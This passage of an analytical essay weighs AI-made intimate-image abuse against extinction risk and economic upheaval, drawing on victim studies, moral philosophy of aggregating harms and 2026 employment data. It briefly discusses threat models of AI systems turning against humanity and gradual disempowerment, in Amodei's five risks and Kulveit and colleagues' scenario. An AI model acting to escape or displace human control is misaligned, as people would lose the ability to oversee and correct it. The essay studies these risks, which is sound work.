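More recent counts of images also show mostly women and girls. The research group AI Forensics studied posts on X about Grok from the week after Christmas 2025. Among the images of people in minimal clothing, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. An AI model judged the ages and identified public figures in only 6% of the generated images, which suggests that the abuse has spread well beyond celebrities. In the IWF's count for the first half of 2026,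 most of the AI-generated abuse images showed girls, and children aged seven to 13 were the most common age group.

Surveys of victims are less one-sided. In Flynn's 2022 survey, men reported higher overall rates of abuse than women. Boys also make up 95% of the under-18s who report sexual extortion to Report Remove, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. In sexual extortion, someone threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays or sends more images. The 95% figure covers real images as well as fakes.

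The surveys may count altered images that men consider trivial, and women may not know about some of the images of them. Neither explanation has much evidence yet. Women and girls clearly appear in most of the images, but nobody has reliably measured their share of the victims.

### What the abuse does to people

Flynn and colleagues also interviewed 15 Australian adults, 11 women and four men, who had been victims of sexual deepfakes. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame, and damage to their work and relationships. Some harm was specific to fakes, because victims had to convince other people that the images weren't real. Threats could be damaging even if nobody carried them out. One woman described "really bad anxiety" because someone could share an image of her at any time.

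A fake can also push a woman out of public life. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student, Riya (not her real name), who was active in several volunteer organisations. Other students circulated sexual images with her face on them, which reached her friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Riya didn't go to the police because she thought they couldn't find the culprits and feared that publicity would make things worse.

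In South Korea, abusers have published fake sexual images alongside victims' names, home addresses and schools. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes a Telegram chat room with more than 220,000 participants. A woman whose picture appeared there could not know which participants had saved it or when one might post it again. The study therefore describes the harm as continuing exposure and uncertainty.

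A girl in Montenegro opened a message from a fake Instagram profile during a school break and found her head on someone else's body. UNICEF Innocenti includes her account in its interviews with more than 100 young people who had experienced online sexual abuse as children. Children in its surveys who had experienced such abuse were four times as likely as their peers to have suicidal thoughts or behaviours, and four times as likely to harm themselves.

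Those last figures are alarming, but they don't measure the effect of AI-made images. UNICEF Innocenti left the question about AI out of its overall measure of abuse, which includes unwanted sexual messages and the sharing of real images. The figures also don't show how much of the distress came from the abuse, since abusers may seek out children who are already unhappy.

The interviews, by contrast, are directly about fakes and show in detail how a fake can disrupt someone's life, but 15 volunteers can't show how often that happens. People who suffered badly may be more willing to talk about it, or less able to. Researchers would learn much more by following victims and similar non-victims for several years.

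### Why the counts can be too low or too high

UNICEF Innocenti warns that its estimates may be too low because some victims never find out that a fake exists. Others keep quiet. Across 21 countries, children told nobody about more than four in ten cases of online sexual abuse, and they reported fewer than 1% to the police, a social worker or a helpline. If British children reported 1% of fake images to Report Remove, the 397 reports in 2025 would represent about 40,000 cases. Victims of fakes may be more willing to come forward because they never shared an intimate picture, but Riya did not come forward.

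Counting victims also leaves out the effects on other people. If a town councillor resigns after a fake nude of her spreads, she counts as one victim, but her voters lose their representative, and another woman may decide not to stand. In a survey of 1,403 UK adults cited by the *International AI Safety Report*, women were significantly more likely than men to fear being targeted with deepfake pornography. That fear doesn't show that women are leaving public life, but none of the prevalence surveys would detect such an effect.

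Counts of images can exaggerate the number of victims, because one person may appear in hundreds of them and some AI-generated images show no real child. UNICEF argues that even those images do harm by normalizing the sexual exploitation of children and increasing demand for abusive material. They also waste the time of police, who may have to work out whether the child in a picture is real and needs rescuing.

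### How severe would the harm have to be to change the ranking?

The earlier comparison with extinction assumed that each victim loses 0.1 healthy life-years, but there is too little research on victims to say whether that is right. A woman whose quality of life falls by a tenth for one year loses 0.1 healthy life-years. If it falls by a fifth for 20 years, she loses four, or 40 times as much.

If the ten-country rate of 2.2% held for the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults, there would be about 128 million adult victims. They would lose about 13 million life-years at an average of 0.1 each, or about 510 million at an average of four. The higher total exceeds the sceptics' estimate of the expected loss from extinction, which was at most 384 million life-years. Someone who shares the sceptics' view of AI and thinks the average victim loses four years should therefore rank intimate-image abuse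 above extinction, if it is right to add up such losses.

Four years is probably too high for an average, since it treats every case as severe and lasting. But the total leaves out children and future victims, while the extinction estimate covers the risk until 2100. For someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 5%, the expected loss from extinction is 16 billion life-years, about 30 times even the higher total for image abuse.

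## Can a wrong done to one person be outweighed by a risk to everyone?

The comparisons with extinction so far have added up life-years lost by different people. Some critics reject adding up losses across people. Others accept it but think it leaves out rights and fairness, or that the people who do it are too removed from the victims to judge.

### Hinton and Whittaker

In May 2023, just after Hinton left Google to warn about AI, a CNN interviewer asked him whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers like Timnit Gebru. Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI group and co-written a paper on how large language models pick up racist and sexist views from their training data. She says Google fired her in 2020 after a dispute over the paper, though Google says she resigned. Hinton replied that the whistleblowers' concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as the idea of AI outsmarting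 people and taking over, according to a transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, left Google in 2019 after organising protests there. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called it stunning that anyone would say present harms aren't existential, when Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers feel them most. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me", coming from a man with millions of dollars. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, called his focus "a privilege". *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that she accused him of skipping over harms including non-consensual pornography of women.

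Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity's survival, while Whittaker was talking about what harms from AI do to the people who suffer them. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because of a false match by facial recognition software, and held her for 11 hours. Her arrest could be called existential only in Whittaker's sense.

Part of Whittaker's objection is factual. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reports that she told an audience in June 2023 that there was no evidence AI was on the brink of malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be". If she is right, extinction ranks lower regardless of who suffers the other harms. Her moral objection has to hold even if she is wrong about this, and Hinton gave a good reply to one version of it in the CNN interview, when he said that "we're all in the same boat" if AI takes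 over. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people Whittaker was speaking up for.

The interviewer had asked whether Hinton should have supported a colleague, and his comparison of severity still doesn't answer that question. He later answered more directly in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), saying that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about her case.

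### Should the numbers count?

In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek made the most radical attack on adding up harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with six swimmers caught by a rising tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Taurek would toss a coin to give each swimmer a 50% chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one. He thought either rescue would be better for the people it saved, but he didn't see for whom it could be better overall.

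*Save the Five* tries to answer Taurek from a premise he could hardly reject, that we should improve a person's chance of survival if doing so makes nobody else worse off. Suppose the roll of a die decided which of six swimmers was alone on one rock and which five were together on another, and nobody knows the result. Sending the boat to the five gives each swimmer a five-in-six chance of rescue, while sending it to the other rock gives each a one-in-six chance. The lifeguard should therefore choose the larger group for the sake of each swimmer individually, without treating five deaths as one large loss. The argument is clearest when nobody knows who is where, though the paper argues that Taurek's view also fails in ordinary rescues of strangers.

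Most people think the number of people harmed matters, but they don't think any number of small harms can outweigh a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined an accident during a World Cup broadcast. As Politika retells it, Jones is getting very painful electric shocks in the transmitter room, and rescuing him would mean interrupting the match, which millions of people are watching, for about fifteen minutes. If the viewers' annoyance can be added together, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones there. Scanlon answers that we should compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's, one at a time, and no single viewer's complaint is anywhere near as strong.

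Limited aggregation is an attempt to respect both judgments. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two widely held beliefs: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, and that we should save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve proposes adding up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, so claims to be spared a headache don't count against a claim to be saved from death.

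If extinction were certain, even someone who objects to adding up harms across people would prevent it before protecting the victim of a fake nude. Death is worse than the abuse, so each person who would die has a stronger claim than the victim. Objections to aggregation can put the victim first only because extinction is uncertain, or because any one project lowers its probability so little.

Limited aggregation can also count against abuse victims. On one test, a lesser harm counts against a greater one if you may refuse to suffer the lesser harm even when suffering it would spare a stranger the greater one. Suppose a woman could save a stranger's life only by letting someone send a fake nude of her to everyone she knows. If she may refuse, enough cases like hers can outweigh a death. But a man who would only be annoyed for an afternoon by an obvious fake ought to put up with it to save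 a life. On this view, no number of cases like his could outweigh a death, and neither could any number of voters briefly misled by a silly advertisement. Any total weighed against deaths would therefore have to leave out the mild cases.

Limited aggregation also has a logical problem. Suppose preventing many cases of paralysis matters more than preventing one death, and preventing an enormous number of broken legs matters more than preventing those cases of paralysis. If a broken leg is too minor to count against a death, then preventing the death matters more than preventing the broken legs, and the three rankings form a cycle. Defenders of the view usually accept such cycles so that headaches can't outweigh lives.

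### One in a million for everyone

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. The first cuts everyone's chance of dying by one in a million. The second stops a man who would otherwise certainly publish fake sexual images of a student, Maya. With 8 billion people in the world, the first policy saves 8,000 lives on average. If those people have 40 years left, that is 320,000 life-years. The second policy saves Maya the equivalent of 0.1 life-years on the earlier assumption, or four if the abuse is severe and lasting.

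The choice looks different if we ask how much each person stands to gain. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years amounts to an average loss of about 21 minutes of life, while Maya is certain to lose the equivalent of five weeks. Someone who compares people's prospects one at a time will therefore help Maya, because she has the most at stake. Philosophers call this the *ex ante* view, because it judges a policy by what each person can expect beforehand. We would also help Maya if we added up only the claims strong enough to compare with hers, since 21 minutes is too little to count against five weeks.

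The *ex post* view is based on outcomes instead. If the policy reduces a risk that strikes people separately, such as a rare side effect of a medicine, about 8,000 people will die without the policy. Nobody can name them in advance, but each will lose far more than Maya, so the government should protect the many.

Extinction differs from a rare side effect because either everyone dies or nobody does. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows why this matters with a philanthropist choosing between two donations. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI research that halves the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country of 100 million, from one in a million to five in ten million. The research saves 50 lives on average, but there is no outcome in which 50 people die. If he treats the patients, the country will almost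 certainly be fine anyway. So if he funds the research, he can't tell the ten that he is letting them die because more people would otherwise die.

Curran discounts each of the 100 million claims by the 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference. In her view, that makes them far too weak to count against near-certain death. Her everyday test case is a man who sees a child choking across a road. He ought to go and help, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him.

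But only one person is at risk in the road example. If a million people each had to take a one-in-10,000 chance of death to save the child, about 100 of them would die, and few of us would think they had to do it. The dispute is about whether small risks to many people can be added together.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that small risks to many people can together outweigh a serious harm to one. In one example, a lottery will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted, who faces certain death. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so the *ex ante* view favours Ted. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong and that the New Yorkers' small claims must count. If their fates were linked, so that there was instead a one-in-10,000 chance of all 8 million dying, each New Yorker would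 face the same risk as before, so their claims should still count.

Francis therefore proposes that a risk of death should always count against a certain death, however small the risk, but with its weight reduced in proportion to its probability. Here is how each approach decides between Maya and everyone else:

| How to judge the policies | If people would die separately | If everyone would die together |
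|---|---|---|
| Add up expected losses | Protect the many | Protect the many |
| Compare each person's prospects beforehand | Help Maya | Help Maya |
| Compare outcomes, discounted as Curran proposes | Protect the many | Help Maya |
| Add up small risks of serious harm, as Francis proposes | Protect the many | Protect the many |

Francis's approach has an awkward result of its own. It can favour sparing a huge population a migraine over saving one Californian whom a lottery will pick to die, because each Californian faces only a tiny risk. Francis replies that we already accept such trade-offs. By a rough estimate in the paper, pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may kill 100 to 330 people a year, but it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop.

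Francis's argument seems stronger to me, at least about large numbers of deaths, because it is hard to accept that 800 people should die so that Ted can live. Curran herself thinks a plausible moral theory should permit work to prevent catastrophes and should also refuse to let trivial harms outweigh a death. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

### The size of the programme, and victims nobody can name

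Curran's conclusion depends on how much a project lowers the risk. If all the world's safety work together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each living person would gain 0.4 life-years on average. If Maya lost 0.1 life-years to the abuse, that gain would be four times her loss, and someone who refuses to add up different people's losses could put the safety work first. If she lost four life-years, the safety work would have to cut the risk by more than ten percentage points to come first.

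p(doom) therefore matters much more here than when we added up losses. On the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12%, removing the whole risk would give each person about two and a half weeks of life, which is half of Maya's smaller loss. A sceptic who compares people strictly one at a time would help Maya. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 5% could still put a large programme first, because removing that risk would give each person two years of life.

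The government also knows who Maya is, which gives her an advantage that most victims lack. A law against apps that undress people in photos mostly protects people who don't know they will need it. Suppose an adult has a 2.2% chance of becoming a victim, the rate in the ten-country survey, and the abuse is as bad as losing 0.1 life-years. Ending such abuse would then be worth about 19 hours of life to an average adult, the same as cutting the chance of extinction by 5.5 in 100,000. The *ex ante* view therefore favours an identifiable victim much more strongly than victims in general.

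### Rights and duties

Maya's loss comes from a man who is choosing to humiliate her, and many people think this changes what others owe her, even if an illness could have caused the same loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares torture with a lightning strike that causes similar injuries. Contractualists, who judge conduct by whether people could justify it to one another, say the torture is morally much worse because another person inflicts it. A utilitarian can agree that the torturer shows a terrible lack of concern for others, but still counts the two injuries as equally bad for the person who has them.

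A right limits what others may do to someone, even when breaking the limit would bring some benefit. The company in the earlier example, whose photo-editing app undressed a stranger, therefore has a duty to stop this, wherever image abuse ranks among global problems. A factory owner who poisons a river can't excuse it by pointing out that malaria kills more people. Giving the profits to a malaria charity wouldn't excuse it either, because the people who drink from the river never agreed to the exchange.

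Most people who believe in rights allow exceptions when enough is at stake. Many would let police search a woman's private photographs without her permission if that were the only way to find a bomb and save a thousand lives, but not if it merely saved an officer an hour's work. A company would need a very unusual emergency to justify leaving on a feature that digitally undresses people in photographs, because switching it off hardly ever puts anyone's life at risk.

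Rights can also support ranking existential risk first, though people who prioritize present harms sometimes treat them as an argument for their side alone. People have a claim that others shouldn't gamble with their lives. If a company's own researchers think its technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, building it exposes billions of people to a danger they never accepted. Removing every fake nude from its platform wouldn't excuse this. It is harder to say whether such a risk violates anyone's rights than whether a fake nude does, because we permit driving, which also puts strangers at risk. But that permission depends on the risk being tiny and on most people benefiting from cars, and neither condition clearly holds for a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

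A donor who caused neither problem is in a different position. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, which could pay for a helpline for victims of image abuse or for research on controlling advanced AI. The people either project would help have no right to that money, and the foundation can't fund both projects in full, so it has to compare them. It can't work out from the fact that abuse violates rights how many violations to prevent before it turns to a risk of death. A young researcher choosing a career has much the same problem.

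This distinction resolves much of the public dispute. Someone can believe that extinction matters most and still think X should have stopped Grok from undressing people in images at once, and a critic who agrees about Grok may have no practical disagreement with her there. The distinction is less useful to governments, which have duties to every citizen but a limited number of investigators. A regulator with one free team must decide whether to have it investigate an undressing app or test a powerful new model. Both jobs are duties, so the regulator can't use the distinction to choose between them.

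### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Perhaps we should account for justice when adding up harms, by giving more weight to those that fall on people who already have less. *On Limited Aggregation* describes Voorhoeve's principle, under which a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain from it and the worse off she would be without it. An extra year of health would then count for more if it went to someone whose life is already hard.

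Only a very large weight would reverse some of the comparisons. At a 5% chance of extinction, the expected loss was about 30 times even the higher total for image abuse, so doubling or tripling the weight of abuse would not change the ranking. A weight of three could matter on the sceptics' estimate. If the average victim loses one life-year, the total loss from image abuse is 128 million life-years, a third of the sceptics' expected loss from extinction, and tripling it would make the two equal.

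People also dispute who should get the extra weight. Most of the people in sexual deepfakes are women, but giving extra weight to every woman would put Taylor Swift ahead of a poor teenage boy being blackmailed with a fake. Weighting by how badly off a person is avoids that, but it misses that fakes of famous women may persuade other women to stay out of public life. That effect is better counted as a separate harm to those other women than as a reason to give more weight to the harm to Swift.

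The usual reply is that extinction would also kill everyone who is badly off. A poor farmer in Malawi would die along with the owners of AI companies, after getting far less from the technology than they did. People who care about justice therefore also have a reason to object to extinction risk, especially to the way a few companies impose it on everyone else. But that reason wouldn't justify telling the farmer that her present problems can wait.

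Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's AI ethics team, says in the Rolling Stone India article that the people who fear extinction most "don't often suffer structural inequality", because they are wealthy, white or male enough to escape it. Surveys give her some support, since most of the AI researchers and risk specialists who took part were men. But the surveys don't show that victims of abuse would rank the risks differently, because nobody has asked them.

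Even if Chowdhury is right about who does the ranking, rich men can still be right about extinction. Their background matters more when the comparison depends on something they have never experienced. A man who has never feared being shown in a fake nude may underestimate the harm, and guessing 0.1 life-years instead of four changes the total more than most justice weights would. Asking victims how much of their health and ordinary life they lost would be a good way to correct his estimate.

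### Bias in both directions

People who put extinction first often suspect that their critics are responding to vivid victims and ignoring numbers. Psychologists have evidence for both tendencies. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave more than twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry girl, Rokia, as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. This "identifiable-victim effect" may be weaker than its reputation, since a larger repeat of the experiment in 2023 found no such difference.

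Scope neglect is the tendency to care about a problem without caring much about its size. In the best-known example, researchers asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who feels about as bad about 8 billion deaths as about 8 million will give extinction too little weight, at least if the badness of each death adds to the total.

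But scope neglect doesn't always favour present victims. A person who can't feel the difference between 8 million deaths and 8 billion probably can't feel the difference between one fake nude and 100 million either. Preferring an identified victim also isn't always a mistake. On the *ex ante* view, Maya has a stronger claim than a stranger who faces a one-in-a-million risk. Calling the preference a bias assumes that this view is wrong, which the philosophers dispute.

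Critics in turn accuse people who work on extinction of being far from the victims and enjoying abstract problems. Whittaker compared fear of superintelligence to children telling ghost stories until everyone is terrified. She also said that present harms were "much harder to solve than war-game hypotheticals". A programmer may well find it more exciting to outwit an imaginary superintelligence than to answer emails from distressed teenagers, and may then find reasons to think the exciting work matters more. Extinction is also a vivid idea that films have depicted for decades.

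Both charges are hard to test on a whole movement, but individuals can test them on themselves. Someone who puts extinction first could imagine that the same 5% risk came from a crop disease, and that the only useful work was inspecting grain stores. If she would lose interest, she was probably drawn more to the puzzle than to the danger. Someone who puts Maya first could imagine that the government has only a forecast that one more student, whose name it doesn't know, will suffer the same abuse this year. If the case seems much less important, he should decide whether he really believes that named victims have stronger claims, or had just been thinking about Maya.

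## Why is economic upheaval placed above both abuses?

People who rank extinction first often rank economic upheaval second, above disinformation and intimate-image abuse. Since losing a job doesn't usually kill people, they justify the second ranking differently, by how many people live on wages and by what else people lose when the wages stop, including political power they may never get back.

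### More than a wage

About 3.6 billion people have jobs. If a tenth of them lost their jobs to AI, that would be 360 million people, almost three times the earlier estimate of 128 million adult victims of AI-made intimate images. If losing a job and suffering this abuse were equally bad on average, the total harm would be equal once AI had put about 3.6% of the world's workers out of work. If the abuse were five times as bad, it would take about 18%. Neither calculation counts the children and partners who depend on a worker's wage.

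People who lose their jobs can also lose their standing and sense of purpose. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the United States, Denmark and India. Pay and benefits were the main motive for only 26% of workers. A third valued their work for its own sake, 23% for the company of other people and 17% for the recognition. These motives were about as common among low earners as among high earners. One in five workers would not leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but may not make up for everything they lose.

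Most people in the survey would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, so money would replace much of what they value. But they were imagining a world where other work still existed. The workers most interested in status would leave for the least money, typically 60% of their pay, and 55% of them planned to start a business or find another job. Those plans would fail if AI had taken the other jobs too.

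### From lost jobs to lost power

Gradual disempowerment is the argument that connects jobs to existential risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need staff, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who impoverishes the population loses revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

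Suppose AI does almost every job better and more cheaply. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to rivals that don't. As wages fall, businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The government collects most of its taxes from AI companies, so it gains little from educating its citizens or keeping them content, and with automated police and weapons it depends less on their consent. People still vote, but their representatives rely on AI advice that they can't check, and the companies that profit from these changes can pay to lobby against limits.

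Economic upheaval could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving the technical problem of making AI obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

In the milder result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might remain comfortable but have little say in anything important. In the more extreme one, they might be unable to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and power. Either would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential.

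Redistribution would help with the poverty but could make the political problem worse. A monthly government payment would keep people fed, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

The same reasoning explains why the change might be hard to reverse. After an ordinary recession, employers need workers again. If employers no longer need anyone, strikes put no pressure on them, and people lose one of their main ways of regaining influence. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer people able to do the work if society wanted humans to do it again.

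Even employers might be unable to stop automation that hurts them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that each decide how much to automate. A firm keeps the savings from replacing its workers but bears only part of the resulting damage, such as the sales that all firms lose when unemployed people spend less. The firms therefore automate so much that owners and workers both end up worse off than if the firms had agreed to hold back. This result comes from a simplified model rather than measurements of a real economy.

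### Would people really lose control?

Critics doubt that losing jobs would lead to losing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people would keep the right to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Retired people in rich countries also do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since pensioners live in societies that still need their children's labour.

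Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that Norway invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But the country was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its history suggests that countries would do better to set up such arrangements while workers still have bargaining power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one, for not adequately explaining how the outcome would come about. This seems a fair criticism of the claim that the loss would be permanent. It is easy to see how workers whom nobody needs would lose bargaining power, but much harder to show that they could never regain it by voting, protesting or owning shares in the machines.

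*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, describes the problem as potentially very important but its likelihood as very uncertain. The guide adds that advanced AI might help people solve the problem if they can trust it. The main menu of the organisation's website lists gradual disempowerment and extreme concentration of power among its priorities, but not job losses, disinformation or image abuse. The menu is only a selection, but it suggests that someone focused on the long-term future may care about unemployment mainly because it could take away people's power. Such a person might rank a severe but temporary loss of jobs much lower.

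### Amodei's five risks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million geniuses, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in a data centre around 2027. He lists five things that a national security adviser should worry about:

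1. AI systems that turn against humanity.
2. People who use AI to cause mass destruction, especially with biological weapons.
3. Governments or companies that use AI to seize power.
4. Economic disruption, through mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
5. Indirect effects of very fast progress, such as a loss of human purpose.

Neither disinformation nor sexual imagery has its own place on the list. Propaganda appears under the seizure of power, as one of four tools that a dictator could use. Amodei is thinking less of fake videos than of a personal AI that gets to know someone over years and shapes all their opinions. He suggests that using powerful AI for mass propaganda could in some cases be a crime against humanity.

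Amodei mentions sexual imagery in only part of one sentence. He accuses some AI companies of "disturbing negligence towards the sexualization of children" and cites this as a reason to doubt that they would control more dangerous systems. He doesn't mention fake nudes of adults, although Grok had flooded X with sexualised images of women weeks earlier.

The essay is a good example of the ranking, but it doesn't list risks strictly by importance. Amodei says he probably worries substantially more about the seizure of power, which is third, than about destruction by individuals and small groups, which is second. He also set out to discuss AI far more capable than today's, so he may have left out fake nudes because people can already make them, not because he thinks they do little harm.

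Amodei includes economic disruption on his list because he doubts that workers displaced by AI could find other work the way farm workers did. When a machine takes over 90% of a job, a worker can spend all her time on the other 10% and produce ten times as much, so her wages may rise. Machines eventually took over nearly all farm work, but the workers found jobs in factories and later in offices. Amodei thinks AI is different because it is improving at almost all mental work at once. A graduate who can't find a job in finance might normally try law or consulting, which need similar abilities, but AI could take the junior jobs in all three. It could also learn whatever new jobs appeared. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

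Some economists reply that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Amodei accepts that some jobs might survive for this reason but thinks the wages could be very low. If AI can do a day's typing for a dollar, few employers will pay a person much more than that.

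He also worries about concentrated wealth. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that a few enormously rich people could control policy if that need disappeared. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of US GDP and that Elon Musk's already exceeds that share. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument, except that in theirs machines hold the power instead of people.

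### What the figures for 2026 measure

The damage that researchers have measured so far is much smaller than these forecasts and falls mainly on people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used US payroll records to compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI. The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris made a similar comparison of hiring in France, which Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* describes. The table shows changes since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

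| What the researchers measured | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| French permanent hires, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| French hires on any contract, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −22.1% | +1% |

The American figures mean that employment of young people in exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed.

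It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original finding, according to Fortune (2026). But that can't easily explain why the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked, or why it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for exposure to rate rises. Some other doubts are harder to dismiss: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps. But other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

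The 28% fall in France was in hiring of young people, not in the number of jobs they held. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that young workers in exposed jobs also left permanent posts 23% less often, so employers had fewer posts to fill. Firms that used AI intensively had no statistically significant fall in total employment compared with other firms. The researchers had data on each firm's AI use only for the start of 2026, well after the gap in hiring had opened, so they couldn't establish that AI caused it. Permanent hiring of young people also fell in the least exposed jobs, which suggests that other factors contributed. Still, ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the fall in the most exposed jobs at about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year, and young people who miss out now may lack the experience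 that employers want later.

Canadian evidence that AI is having a large effect on the labour market is weaker still, although the Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports signs that some people find it harder to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Counts of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI could overstate its effect on employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) points out that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. The counts could also greatly understate the effect, since they leave out people who were never hired.

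A country's unemployment rate would rise sharply if AI caused mass joblessness, but it is a poor measure of new graduates' prospects. They are a small part of the workforce, and those who give up looking for work or go back to university don't count as unemployed.

Labour's share of income looks more worrying because it has fallen in many countries over recent decades, but workers can earn more even as their share shrinks. If an economy grows from 100 to 150 while workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, their income rises from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that a lower share would raise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices. Labour's share is a better measure of who holds economic power than of hardship, so it matters most to people who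 worry about disempowerment.

### Present harm and expected harm

Judged only by what has already happened, intimate-image abuse should probably rank above economic upheaval. If the 2.2% rate found across ten countries holds in France, more than a million French adults have been victims of AI-made intimate images. The fall in permanent hiring of young people there is about 75,000 a year, and AI may have caused only part of it.

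The ranking therefore depends on what people expect AI to do next. Suppose they fear that it will leave a fifth of the world's workers jobless. If losing a job is as bad as the average case of abuse, the chance of such job losses has to be about 18% for the expected number of jobless people to match the 128 million abuse victims. Someone who believes Amodei's forecast may well put the chance higher, while someone who expects AI to spread like earlier office software will put it far lower. The abuse could also grow, because AI capable of replacing a fifth of workers would make fakes even easier to produce. If the number of victims doubled, the chance would have to be 36%.

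Disinformation is easier to place below economic upheaval, because its largest harms are also forecasts. Researchers have measured a fall in young people's hiring, though they dispute the cause. They have also looked for large effects of AI fakes on elections, but have not found them. The specialists in the Delphi study thought inequality and unemployment were slightly more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, even with precautions.

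Gradual disempowerment could push economic upheaval far above both abuses, since even a small chance of permanently losing control means a huge expected harm. But the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who includes disempowerment in her p(doom) can't count it again to show that unemployment is a terrible harm in its own right.

### How fast could it happen?

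Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of extinction forecasts, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they don't think its effects will arrive as fast. With Rishi Bommasani, they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that changes in people and organisations will set the pace. Factory owners, for example, could buy electric motors in the 1890s but saw the largest gains only in the 1920s, after rebuilding their factories around them. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans likewise has to retrain its staff and settle who is liable for a missed tumour.

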